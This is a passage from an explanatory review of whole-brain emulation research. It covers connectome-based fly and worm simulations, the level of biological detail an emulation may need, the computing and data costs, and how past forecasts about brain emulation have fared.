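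The model also missed the cell type Usnea, which has a strong effect on feeding. The team suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, so they reduced the activity of a gene that cells need to process these molecules. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. As in the worm, some signals that matter for behaviour do not appear in the wiring diagram.

The exact value of W, the model's one fitted number, mattered little. Lowering it by 30 per cent reduced accuracy from 91 to 85 per cent, and raising it by the same amount reduced accuracy to 88 per cent. The biological assumption that glutamate always inhibits mattered more. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the rate of false positives in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

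### A visual system trained to see motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the fly's wiring and trained it to perform a task, instead of fixing its neurons' properties in advance. The model covers the motion pathways of the optic lobe, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eye, and has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The team combined partial reconstructions into one local wiring pattern and repeated it across 721 columns, each corresponding to one facet of the eye.

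Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a response time, and all connections between the same two types share a strength per synapse. This leaves 734 free parameters. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate well over a million.

During training, the model's light-sensing cells received naturalistic video. A second, smaller network used the activity of the simulated neurons to estimate how each part of the scene was moving. It received activity from only one moment at a time, so the fly network had to do the comparison between moments that detecting motion requires. The training program adjusted the fly network's 734 parameters to improve the estimates. The team used no recordings of neural activity.

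The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 published studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges and T5 cells that of dark edges. They got the timing or direction of some responses wrong, such as the Tm4 cell's response to brief flashes.

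To find out what the wiring contributed, the researchers removed one part of the model at a time. With the full connectome but random parameters, the model predicted preferences for light or dark well but motion detection poorly. When trained with only a list of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly. Wiring and signs were therefore enough to predict light or dark preferences, but predicting motion detection also required suitable parameters.

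This success may be hard to repeat elsewhere in the brain. Motion vision is one of the fly's best-understood functions, so the researchers knew what task to train the model on. For many other circuits, nobody knows the task. The model was also checked against results already in the literature. It makes new predictions too, such as that a cell type called TmY3 may belong to a separate motion pathway, and testing those in live flies would be more convincing.

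### When the wiring leaves activity undetermined

Even in the visual system, models with the same wiring and task reached different solutions. In real flies, the T4c cell responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the 50 models, but in others it responded most to downward motion or had no preferred direction. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward models, 5.316 for the downward models and 5.357 for those with no preference, so having the direction backwards went with an error less than half a per cent higher.

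A two-neuron example shows how this ambiguity arises. Suppose each neuron excites the other through a connection of strength 1, and each multiplies its input by a gain g, which the connectome does not reveal. Activity then changes by a factor of g at every step. If g is 0.9, activity falls to 12 per cent of its starting value after 20 steps. If g is 1.1, it grows almost sevenfold. The wiring is identical in both cases, but a short recording from one neuron would distinguish them.

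Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of this problem. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network, which stands in for the brain. Both have the same wiring, but the student's neurons and synapses start with different properties. The preprint of the paper reports that a connectome is often not enough to determine the activity, even when the network performs a known task. If the student also has to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it can predict the activity of the rest.

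The number of neurons that researchers need to record depends on the dimensionality of the activity rather than the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the activity. If 10,000 neurons all follow mixtures of 20 patterns, recording tens of them might be enough, whereas 10,000 unrelated neurons would require far more. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied the theory to the larval fly's motor circuit and the adult fly's head-direction system, which tracks where the fly is facing. According to the abstract of a talk on the seminar site World Wide (2024), researchers can also use the theory to identify the most useful neurons to record.

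When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the versions of their visual models in which T4c had the correct preference, two of the cells that feed into T4c also had the correct preferences.

If this works in mammals, researchers would not need to record every neuron, so the shortage of recordings may be less serious than it looks from the percentages. But the most useful neurons may lie deep in the brain, where light cannot reach them. Whole-brain activity during natural behaviour probably also has many more dimensions than activity in a single circuit. Most importantly, the student and teacher follow the same equations. If real neurons also use signals that the model omits, such as neuropeptides, the model may fit the recorded neurons and still be wrong about the others.

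### The virtual fly of March 2026

In March 2026, a co-founder of the company Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. The company's own account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as an integration of existing brain and body models. Philip Shiu, the lead author of the 2024 brain model, was part of the team. The simulation repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds:

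1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The 2024 brain model calculates the response.
3. A few output neurons set simple commands. For example, two types called DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, and MN9 controls feeding.
4. Separate controllers turn the commands into movements of the joints. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

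The wiring and the choice of neurons come from the fly. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The team chose by hand how strongly events activate the senses and how much each output neuron affects movement. FlyWire covers only the brain, not the nerve cord that coordinates the legs, so the walking came from controllers that had learned to imitate real flies.

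Eon Systems acknowledges that its virtual fly uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. The company included the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. The virtual fly also largely lacks learning, hunger and other internal states. The company says its results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

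Experiments support the feeding and grooming circuits, since Shiu and colleagues had tested their predictions in live flies. The video adds little to that evidence. It shows that the circuits can trigger actions in a simulated body, but the trained controllers produce the smooth walking that makes the fly look alive.

### Fly brains that "play" video games

After researchers published the male fly's map in September 2026, hobbyists connected it to video games. The Italian technology site ilSoftware.it reports that Alex Wormuth linked a simulation of the whole network to the shooting game *DOOM*. His program converts brightness and colour on the screen into signals for particular visual neurons, then translates the activity of other neurons into commands to move, turn or shoot. When the player's character takes damage, the program activates two dopamine-releasing cells to test whether the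 network can learn to play better. Other developers connected the map to *Super Mario 64* and *Minecraft*.

The wiring came from a fly, but the developers decided which cells controlled which commands. No neuron in a real fly controls firing a gun, so the choice of cell for that command cannot be biologically right or wrong. ilSoftware.it similarly warns readers not to think of the project as a digital fly that plays by itself. Its article mentions no comparison with a shuffled network, so it is unclear whether the fly's wiring helped.

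### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that realistic behaviour can be misleading. They connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk.

The model has three parts:

- **Input.** The fly's body has 148 sensors for the position and movement of its legs and body. The team connected them at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons.
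- **Brain.** A network of the worm's 302 neurons processes the signals, with connection strengths based on synapse counts. The team did not train this part.
- **Output.** An artificial neural network converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The team trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and keeps adjusting itself to earn a higher score. Here, the score rose as the joints moved more like those of real walking flies.

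The model walked very realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs. Yet worms have no legs, so their sensory neurons don't detect the angles of leg joints. The simulated worm neurons were active in regular cycles mainly because the stepping legs sent them rhythmic signals. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce an animal's behavior even if its internal workings differ from the animal's.

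This is a strong argument against using walking alone as a test of an emulation, but it does not show that every embodied model is meaningless. In Eon's fly, dust activates neurons that detect touch in a real fly, and the signal passes through a circuit that controls grooming in a real fly. The sphinx has no such correspondence at any stage. Brunton and colleagues themselves think useful virtual animals are possible if modellers connect the brain to the right muscles and sensors and test the predictions in experiments.

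The journal *eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with three public reviews and an editorial assessment, which called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid. The first reviewer agreed that Eon's talk of "brain uploading" was deceptive, but thought the paper's response also lacked rigour. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have done the worm brain's job equally well, because all the learning took place in the output network, but they did not test this. The reviewer asked them to replace the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled one or some simpler system.

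The other two reviewers pointed out that walking may be a special case. Crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm, and they might fail at a task such as navigating by sight. The third reviewer also asked how the team would have recognised the problem if they had used a fly's brain with the correct sensory connections and had not known in advance that the result was meaningless. The published version does not answer the question.

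### An untrained connectome in a body

Part of the answer is to avoid training and compare the real wiring with a shuffled version. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, an October 2026 preprint, using a map of another female fly's brain and nerve cord. Their network has 172,433 cells, about 6,400 of which may not be neurons. They kept every parameter from Shiu and colleagues' model at its published value.

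Fixed rules connect the network to the NeuroMechFly body. Odours and approaching objects activate the matching sensory neurons, and the firing of the leg motor neurons sets the gait. The strength of each turn also depends on DNa02 and on the output of the mushroom body, a brain region involved in learning about smells.

| Model | Brain wiring | Link to movement | Trained parts |
|---|---|---|---|
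| Eon Systems' fly | Female fly (brain) | A few output neurons, with effects set by hand | Walking controllers and visual model |
| *DOOM* demonstration | Male fly (brain and nerve cord) | Game commands assigned by the developer | An attempt at learning from damage |
| Digital sphinx | Worm | Trained network | The link to movement |
| Minnick and colleagues' fly | Female fly (brain and nerve cord) | Fixed rules | None for navigation |

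The team placed 20 simulated flies, each with different random inputs and starting conditions, in nine arenas with a total of 32 odour sources behind walls. For comparison, they rewired the network so that each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners.

| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired network | 18% |
| Mushroom body disabled | 11% |
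| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The large gap between the real and rewired networks is good evidence that the particular wiring matters, but not that it produced all of the behaviour. The turning rule relies on existing knowledge that the mushroom body's output cells promote either approach or avoidance. Rewiring the network scrambles the signals that reach these cells, so the rule stops working. Disabling the mushroom body was also bound to impair steering, because the rule uses its output directly.

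Outside the body, Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known functions, after writing down what would count as success. Seven passed, including the sugar and bitter pathways and one of the routes that trigger an escape jump. Four gave partial results and four failed. Pathways that supplied at least 2 per cent of the target neuron's input generally worked, while those that supplied almost none did not.

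Some of the successes were only approximate. Sugar activated MN9, but at fewer than two spikes a second, and only when the sensory neurons fired at 200 spikes a second. Shiu and colleagues had chosen W to produce a strong response at 100. The response may be weaker because the new map has 35.7 million synapses in the brain and nerve cord, compared with about 50 million in FlyWire's brain alone, so the same W gives weaker connections. DNa02 passed because it increased the activity of the leg motor neurons on its own side, but in the simulated body this turned the fly away from that side, and a real fly turns towards it.

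The failures had specific causes. The neuron that triggers the escape jump could not activate its muscle's motor neuron until the team added an electrical connection by hand to represent the gap junctions that the map misses. Some steering neurons had the expected effect only when the team gave every neuron a low level of background activity. In the smell circuit, a single odour activated 68 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. Reducing one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength lowered the typical figure to about 7 per cent. The software had also misidentified the transmitter of a large inhibitory neuron in this circuit, so the model treated the neuron as excitatory.

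Shiu and colleagues had already listed gap junctions, background activity, differences between receptors and transmitter errors among the limits of their model. Moving the model to a second fly and giving it a body therefore exposed known gaps rather than a need for a new kind of biological detail.

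## How much biological detail an emulation needs

In 2007 and again in 2025, specialists in brain emulation described roughly the same target: accurate wiring, neurons that fire spikes, and perhaps some of the chemistry inside and between cells. Biologists learned a great deal about neurons in between, but for most of their discoveries, nobody has tested whether a whole-brain model is worse without them. Details that have to be measured throughout a brain could delay emulation much longer than details that only need more computing, which will probably cause short delays.

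### The eleven levels of the 2008 roadmap

In May 2007, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on what brain emulation would take. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, with eleven levels of detail adapted from a scheme by John Fiala, one of the participants.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Computational modules, as in classic AI |
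| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spikes, firing properties and changing synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | How proteins combine into complexes |
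| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

From level 4 on, each level adds detail to the one before. The computing power required rises steeply towards level 11, but the modeller needs less theory, because physicists understand molecules far better than anyone understands what a brain region computes.

In an informal poll at the workshop, participants generally put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two thought simpler models might do. Two others thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, but later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers understood the basics. Fiala considered level 4 the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain. He thought level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, proteins and random variation at synapses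 contribute.

The two participants who expected later emulations to be simpler raised the possibility that research can reduce the detail an emulation needs as well as increase it, because a modeller who understands a mechanism may be able to replace it with a shortcut. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake leaves out this possibility.

Any shortcut depends on the brain having the kind of layer that The New Atlantis described, above which the finer details make no difference. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A turbulent fluid has no such layer, because small eddies keep influencing large ones. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, so small disturbances in a brain sometimes grow. They suggest tolerating errors smaller than the brain's own noise. Brains work despite that noise, so the behavior of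 a model with such small errors would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original brain might have behaved.

However, the poll's range of 4 to 6 was based on opinion rather than experiment, and listing the levels does not establish which one is sufficient. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, objects that its white paper dealt almost exclusively with capturing the brain's structure. It did not address system identification, the problem of working out an unknown system's rules from its inputs and outputs, which Koene considers fundamental to the question of detail.

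### What the 2025 criteria changed

Zanichelli and colleagues replaced the single ladder with separate 0-to-3 scales. In their table, the label "minimal brain emulation" appears beside the highest scores, but the caption applies the term only to the requirements in bold type. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, describes in words a minimum that is much easier to meet.

| Feature | 2008 roadmap, levels 4–6 | 2025 table, highest score | 2025 web edition, minimum |
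|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron model | Point neurons at level 4, compartments from level 5 | Compartments | At least point neurons |
| Wiring | A scan that resolves synapses and the thinnest axons | Complete, verified connectome | Accurate connectome |
| Coverage | Whole brain and some of the body | About the whole body | About all neurons |
| Cell types | Implied by firing properties | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Diverse |
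| Plasticity | Changing synapses from level 4 | Connections that grow and disappear | Not listed |
| Neuromodulation | From level 5 | Interacting systems with feedback | Not listed |
| Timing | Depends on the level | Microseconds or faster | Timescale of spikes |

The web edition's minimum is close to level 4 of the roadmap, and the highest scores in the table are close to level 5 with some additions. Both fall within or near the range the workshop favoured. The human-sized simulations meet neither standard, because their builders inferred the wiring from MRI.

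Small differences in wording can decide whether a model counts as a whole brain. Shiu and colleagues' fly model contains about 92 per cent of the neurons in the FlyWire map, which meets the full report's 90 per cent threshold but not the web edition's 95 per cent. The model would also fail on cell types, because all its neurons have the same properties except for whether they excite or inhibit. Schons's own standard for a faithful emulation, given in his guide, allows milliseconds where the table specifies microseconds. According to the Asimov Press essay, there is no official list of the necessary components.

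The clearest additions since 2008 are non-neuronal cells and the growth and pruning of connections. Neither appears in the roadmap's eleven levels, though the roadmap discusses glia (the brain's supporting cells) in a chapter on complications, and its definition of a species-generic emulation already requires the full human capacity to learn. The 2025 criteria drop levels 7 to 11, which cover protein concentrations and finer detail. They leave open the role of gap junctions, hormones, ion concentrations and the diffusion of signalling molecules. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, which variables are essential is a strictly empirical question.

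The scanning requirement has not grown either. The workshop asked for voxels of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, or 1,250 cubic nanometres. Connectomics laboratories now aim for voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres a side, or 1,000 to 8,000 cubic nanometres.

This is only moderate evidence against the claim that the required level of detail has risen. Zanichelli and colleagues adopted Sandberg and Bostrom's framework and thank Sandberg for his advice, so the two standards are not independent. Both could also require too little detail. A better test is to examine how a model behaves without the features that the standards might be missing.

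### Computation in dendrites

A point neuron just adds up its inputs, wherever they arrive, but a real neuron's dendrites can do more. In 2020, Gidon and colleagues recorded from human cortical neurons in surgically removed tissue. They found that calcium carried electrical pulses in the dendrites, and that these pulses were strongest when the input only just exceeded the threshold and weaker when it rose further.

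With such pulses, a single model neuron could compute exclusive-or, responding to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. No point neuron can do this, because its firing threshold is positive, so if each weighted input exceeds the threshold alone, their sum does too. Gidon and colleagues showed the computation in a model based on their recordings, not in a living person's brain, so how often people's neurons use it is unknown.

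In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London estimated the complexity of a whole neuron. They fed random input to a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors, one class of synaptic receptor, from the cell model, one hidden layer was enough. NMDA receptors pass more current when the surrounding membrane is already excited, so neighbouring inputs reinforce one another.

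The number of layers depends on how well that kind of network suits the task, so the result does not show that each neuron is as complicated as a deep network, as many readers concluded. In 2023, Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed cell model with a compact model neuron that had slowly fading internal memories and about 8,000 adjustable parameters, where the deep network had used millions. The two workshop participants expected this kind of simplification.

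Models that leave out dendrites are clearly worse at predicting the activity of single cortical cells. For whole networks, the evidence is mixed. Point neurons did well on the fly's feeding and grooming reflexes, but a fly has none of the large pyramidal cells that Beniaguev and colleagues studied. Nobody has compared point neurons with branching ones in a mammalian network whose wiring has been measured.

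Adding dendrites to an emulation mainly increases the computation it needs. The shape of every dendrite is already in the connectome. The modeller also needs to know which ion channels the branches contain, but laboratories can estimate that for each cell type from a limited number of recordings.

### Gap junctions

A gap junction is among the easiest parts of a neuron to simulate. The current between two connected cells is

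I = g × (V₁ − V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are their voltages and g is the conductance of the junction. The computer needs one subtraction and one multiplication per junction at each step.

Leaving out gap junctions can disable a pathway completely. In 2002, Deans and colleagues studied mice that lacked connexin36, the protein from which many neurons build these junctions. In these mice, signals from the rods, which detect dim light, failed to reach many of the cells that send visual information to the brain. The escape pathway in Minnick and colleagues' fly model also failed without an electrical connection.

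Gap junctions therefore meet the strict test for a necessary feature, at least in some circuits. However, they are often not visible in electron-microscope images at the resolution used for large brain maps. Even when a junction is visible, modellers cannot determine its conductance from the image, and other signals can change that conductance. Fluorescent labels for connexin36 in expanded tissue could show where the junctions are. For existing electron-microscope maps, modellers would have to infer the junctions from cell type.

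### Glia

The best evidence that glia compute something comes from larval zebrafish. In 2019, Mu and colleagues placed larvae in a virtual environment and switched off the visual motion that normally follows a swimming stroke, so the fish seemed not to move forward. After tens of seconds of this, the fish stopped swimming for a while.

Whole-brain recordings showed that neurons that release noradrenaline responded to each failed attempt, and that the calcium level in nearby glial cells rose as failures accumulated. The glia then suppressed swimming. By destroying some cells and artificially activating others, the team established that the glia caused the change in behaviour.

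A model made only of neurons could not count failures unless its builders had given some neurons a job that glia do in the fish. A model fitted to recordings might well give neurons that job, but its predictions would be wrong as soon as someone altered the glia. The effect of leaving out glia in the rest of the brain is much less certain. One could test it by adding recordings of glia to the input for forecasts of brain activity, such as those in ZAPBench, and measuring whether predictions for the neurons improve.

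The extra computing looks modest, because the glial signal in this experiment changes over seconds and a program could update it thousands of times less often than the neurons' voltages. Brain maps already include the shapes of glia, since an electron microscope photographs everything in the block. Researchers still need recordings of glial activity in living animals and experiments that show which neurons the glia affect.

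### Neuromodulation

An early experiment on lobsters showed that one wiring diagram can produce several behaviours. In 1986, Flamm and Harris-Warrick removed the small group of neurons that controls a spiny lobster's stomach movements and bathed the neurons in dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. Each chemical produced a different rhythm from the same cells and synapses.

A static model of that circuit could reproduce one of the rhythms but not the others. Leaving out neuropeptides also makes predictions for particular neurons in the worm inaccurate. Neuromodulation probably matters most when an animal changes state, such as becoming hungry or frightened, and short recordings of a restrained animal contain few such changes.

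A simple model of neuromodulation needs little computing. The program can store one concentration for each chemical in each small region and use it to adjust how strongly the neurons there respond. To set those adjustments, modellers need to know which receptors each neuron has, how much of each chemical reaches it, and how the combination affects it. Fluorescent sensors now exist for some of these chemicals, but Zanichelli and colleagues say the sensors cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of modulatory signals known in the brains they reviewed. Chemicals can also interact, so testing them one at a time may not predict the effect of two together.

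### Plasticity

In 2015, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues taught mice to balance on a turning rod. They had given the mice a light-sensitive protein that gathered at recently strengthened synapses. Shining light on the motor cortex shrank those synapses, and the mice lost much of the skill they had just learned. Shrinking synapses that had grown during a different task did not have this effect.

The experiment suggests that part of what an animal has learned is stored in the sizes of particular synapses. This partly helps anyone who wants to copy an individual, because an electron microscope can measure synapse size. A copy with the same synapse sizes would begin with some of the original's memories, even if its synapses could not change.

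A model with fixed synapses could not store lasting new memories in them. How much this matters depends on how long a period the model must cover. A reflex that lasts half a second needs little or no plasticity, but a model that must match an animal for a week probably needs it. The roadmap's higher success criteria all require learning, so for them the only question is which rule the synapses follow.

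That rule has become more complicated since 2008. A standard version, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one. In 2017, Bittner and colleagues found a different rule in the hippocampus of mice. A single burst of activity in a neuron's dendrites strengthened inputs that were active seconds before or after it, and one burst could be enough to make the neuron respond to a new place. A model that used only the millisecond rule would miss this kind of learning, so the finding adds to the list of things that an emulation of a mammal probably needs.

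Including plasticity in an emulation requires more computation and more experimental data. The program has to keep updating the strength of every synapse. Researchers can't get the learning rule from a dead brain, so they have to watch synapses change in living tissue, and different types of synapse may follow different rules.

### The price of five compartments and the price of one molecule

A mouse brain shows how unequal these costs are. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million operations a second, for a point neuron, and 4 million, for a neuron with five compartments. The ratio is about 13, and

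log₂(4 / 0.3) ≈ 3.7

so the more detailed neuron costs fewer than four doublings of computing power. If the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles every two years, the delay is about seven and a half years.

Five compartments may be too few to reproduce the dendrites that Gidon and colleagues recorded. The Fugaku simulation used hundreds. If computing needs grew in proportion to the number of compartments, 300 would need 60 times as much computing as five, or another six doublings, and the total delay would be about 19 years. The web edition's figure for a whole mouse brain is also much higher than the per-neuron range implies, at 5 to 10 million billion operations a second, or 70 to 140 million per neuron. The top of that range is about nine doublings, or 18 years, away from the point neuron that needs the least computing. Even a large disagreement about how much computing a neuron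 needs therefore moves the date by a decade or two.

These calculations cover processing only. Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware limits for mammalian brains are now memory and the speed of the links between processors. Both can improve more slowly than processing.

Suppose an accurate model also needs the amount of one receptor protein at every synapse. At about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres has about 220 billion synapses. Storing one four-byte number for each takes 0.9 terabytes. The web edition puts the memory for a mouse simulation at 1 to 2 terabytes, so the new numbers would roughly double it at most, and a computing cluster could easily hold that much.

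Getting the numbers is much harder. A laboratory would have to label the protein throughout the brain, image the brain finely enough to assign each spot of colour to a synapse, and check that brightness reflects the amount of protein. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that the amount of data and the cost rise roughly in proportion to the number of staining rounds. Payne hopes that light microscopes will image a mouse brain for $20–30 million. If each round cost that much and covered three proteins, measuring 30 proteins would take ten rounds and $200–300 million, as much as Wellcome's estimate for imaging the brain with electron microscopes.

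No data yet show how fast that price will fall. Schons wrote in October 2025 that no molecularly annotated connectome existed. The price may fall quickly once laboratories start making them, as the labour of proofreading did between the hemibrain and FlyWire, but forecasters can't assume it will. The project's summary sheet, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), also names experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

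Measuring molecules in a sample of cells of each type would take less work than measuring them throughout the brain. The Allen Institute's 2023 atlas sorts the cells of a mouse brain into about 5,300 groups by the genes they use. Measuring 100 cells in each group would mean 530,000 cells, less than 1 per cent of the number of neurons in the brain. If cells of one type have much the same receptors, this method would suit an emulation of a typical mouse. It would miss differences between synapses that result from what an animal has learned, so it would be much less useful for copying an individual.

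### Circuits that work with different parameters

Some of this precision may be unnecessary. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder built a three-neuron model of the circuit that produces one of the rhythms in a lobster's stomach. They simulated more than 20 million combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties and compared the resulting rhythms with recordings from real lobsters. About 450,000 combinations, or 2 per cent, produced rhythms within the range of the recordings, although their parameters differed widely.

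Many combinations of parameter values can give the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. This suggests that a modeller does not have to find the one correct value of every parameter. Animals seem to rely on degeneracy too, because synapse strengths and ion channel numbers vary from one healthy animal to the next.

But 98 per cent of the combinations failed, so the parameters have to fit one another. In 2002, Golowasch and colleagues averaged the parameters of many versions of a model neuron that all fired in the same pattern. The average neuron fired differently. Within a single version, a strong current had compensated for a weak one, and averaging destroyed the match. Measuring molecules by cell type could run into the same problem, because the average of 100 cells may describe a cell that could not work.

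Degeneracy also makes matching a circuit's behaviour weaker evidence that a model is correct. Two versions of a circuit with the same rhythm can respond differently when conditions change. Tang and colleagues found in 2012 that crabs' stomach circuits, which keep similar rhythms across a wide range of temperatures, break down at high temperatures in ways that vary between animals. A model fitted only to the normal rhythm might break down in the wrong way, or not at all. Models of the fly's visual system had the same weakness, since versions with opposite preferences for up and down performed almost equally well.

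How much degeneracy helps therefore depends on the goal. Any of the 450,000 versions might be good enough for a brain that behaves like a typical member of its species. But if the copy has to react to a drug or an injury as one particular animal would, the modeller needs that animal's version.

### A network that predicts the mouse's visual cortex

A modeller could leave out nearly all the biology if an emulation only had to predict neural activity. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching natural films. The network predicts each recorded neuron's response from the film and measurements of the mouse's eyes and running.

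The network learned general features of mouse vision, so with a small amount of new data it could predict how neurons would respond in a mouse it had not seen before. It also predicted responses to stimuli unlike its training films, such as moving dots and patterns of noise. When the team applied it to the MICrONS mouse, what it had learned about each neuron's responses also helped predict the cell's type and connections. The network contains no ion channels, neuropeptides or glia, and the team did not give it the wiring diagram.

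Researchers often call such a network a digital twin. Sandberg and Bostrom's mathematical definition shows why it is not an emulation. They describe a brain by two rules, one for how its state x changes in response to input I, and one for how the state produces output O:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state and rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if its output stays close enough to the brain's when both receive the same input. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as f, apart from a one-to-one translation between the two sets of states. Wang and colleagues trained their network to match the brain's output, and the training did not require F to resemble f.

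The digital twin can't show what happens when a neuron is silenced. In a mouse, this changes the input to thousands of other neurons, but the twin predicts each neuron's response from the film and the animal's behaviour, not from signals from the other recorded neurons, so switching one off leaves the rest unchanged. The twin also can't show the effect of a drug that blocks a receptor, because it has no receptors. It covers visual areas while a mouse watches a screen and does not produce the mouse's next action.

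Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, argues in its study of how much computing power would match the human brain that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. The digital twin shows that a program can summarise much of the visual cortex's response to a film without simulating the cortex's biological parts, but it does not show which of those parts an emulation could omit.

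But a twin can help answer that second question. Its accuracy gives a rough lower limit on how much of the neurons' activity can be predicted from the film and the animal's movements. Researchers could build a model of the same cubic millimetre from its wiring and compare the two on films that neither has seen. If the wiring model did worse, they could add dendrites, gap junctions or neuromodulation one at a time and see which addition closed the gap. They would then have to silence some neurons in a living mouse and repeat the comparison, because the twin is not a benchmark for how the rest of the circuit should respond.

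## How the dated forecasts have fared

Forecasts about computer hardware have come fairly close to their dates, but forecasts about brains have mostly been wrong where their dates have passed. The largest error is Kurzweil's claim that the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year. At that rate, scans would have become about two million times finer between 2005 and 2026, but scans of living people have become only a few times finer. The dates forecast for a complete human emulation have not yet arrived.

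Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project, made one of the failed forecasts. In 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that a detailed, functional artificial human brain was possible within ten years, MyJoyOnline reported.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Kurzweil: the resolution of brain scanning doubles each year | Every year | Missed in living people |
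| 2005 | Kurzweil: supercomputers have the hardware to emulate human intelligence | 2010 | Met, on his own estimate of the power needed |
| 2005 | Kurzweil: personal computers have it too | 2020 | Missed, narrowly at the low end of his estimate |
| 2005 | Kurzweil: detailed understanding of how all brain regions work | 2025 | Missed |
| 2005 | Kurzweil: effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Depends on whether language models count |
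| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom: human emulation is possible, if level 5 of their scale is detailed enough | 2050 | Not yet due |
| 2009 | Markram: a detailed, functional artificial human brain | 2019 | Missed |
| 2010 | Kurzweil: the brain's basic functions reverse-engineered | 2030 | Not yet due |
| 2011 | Allen and Greaves: no singularity before this date | 2045 | Not yet due |
| 2024 | Kurzweil: nanobots copy the data in a living brain | Early 2040s | Not yet due |

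### Kurzweil's dates for understanding the brain

Kurzweil has given several dates for reverse-engineering the brain. In his 2005 book, he promised a detailed understanding of every region "within two decades". He called it conservative to expect effective models by the mid-2020s in an interview excerpted by Econlib (2005). In another interview about the book, on the management writer Tom Peters's website (*Kurzweil, Ray*), he expected the operating principles of all the regions by the late 2020s. He chose 2029 in a talk reported by the MIT Alumni Association. When the press reported in 2010 that he had said 2020, he corrected the date to 2030, according to The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010).

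The 2025 version has failed, since biologists cannot yet explain the whole nervous system of a worm in that much detail. The 2030 version will be harder to score because, as the NESS points out, it covers only the brain's "basic functions", which is vague enough for Kurzweil to declare success at almost any time. The forecast about software models is also hard to score. Language models now do much of what people mean by intelligent work, but their developers did not build them by copying brain regions, which is how Kurzweil expected to get the software.

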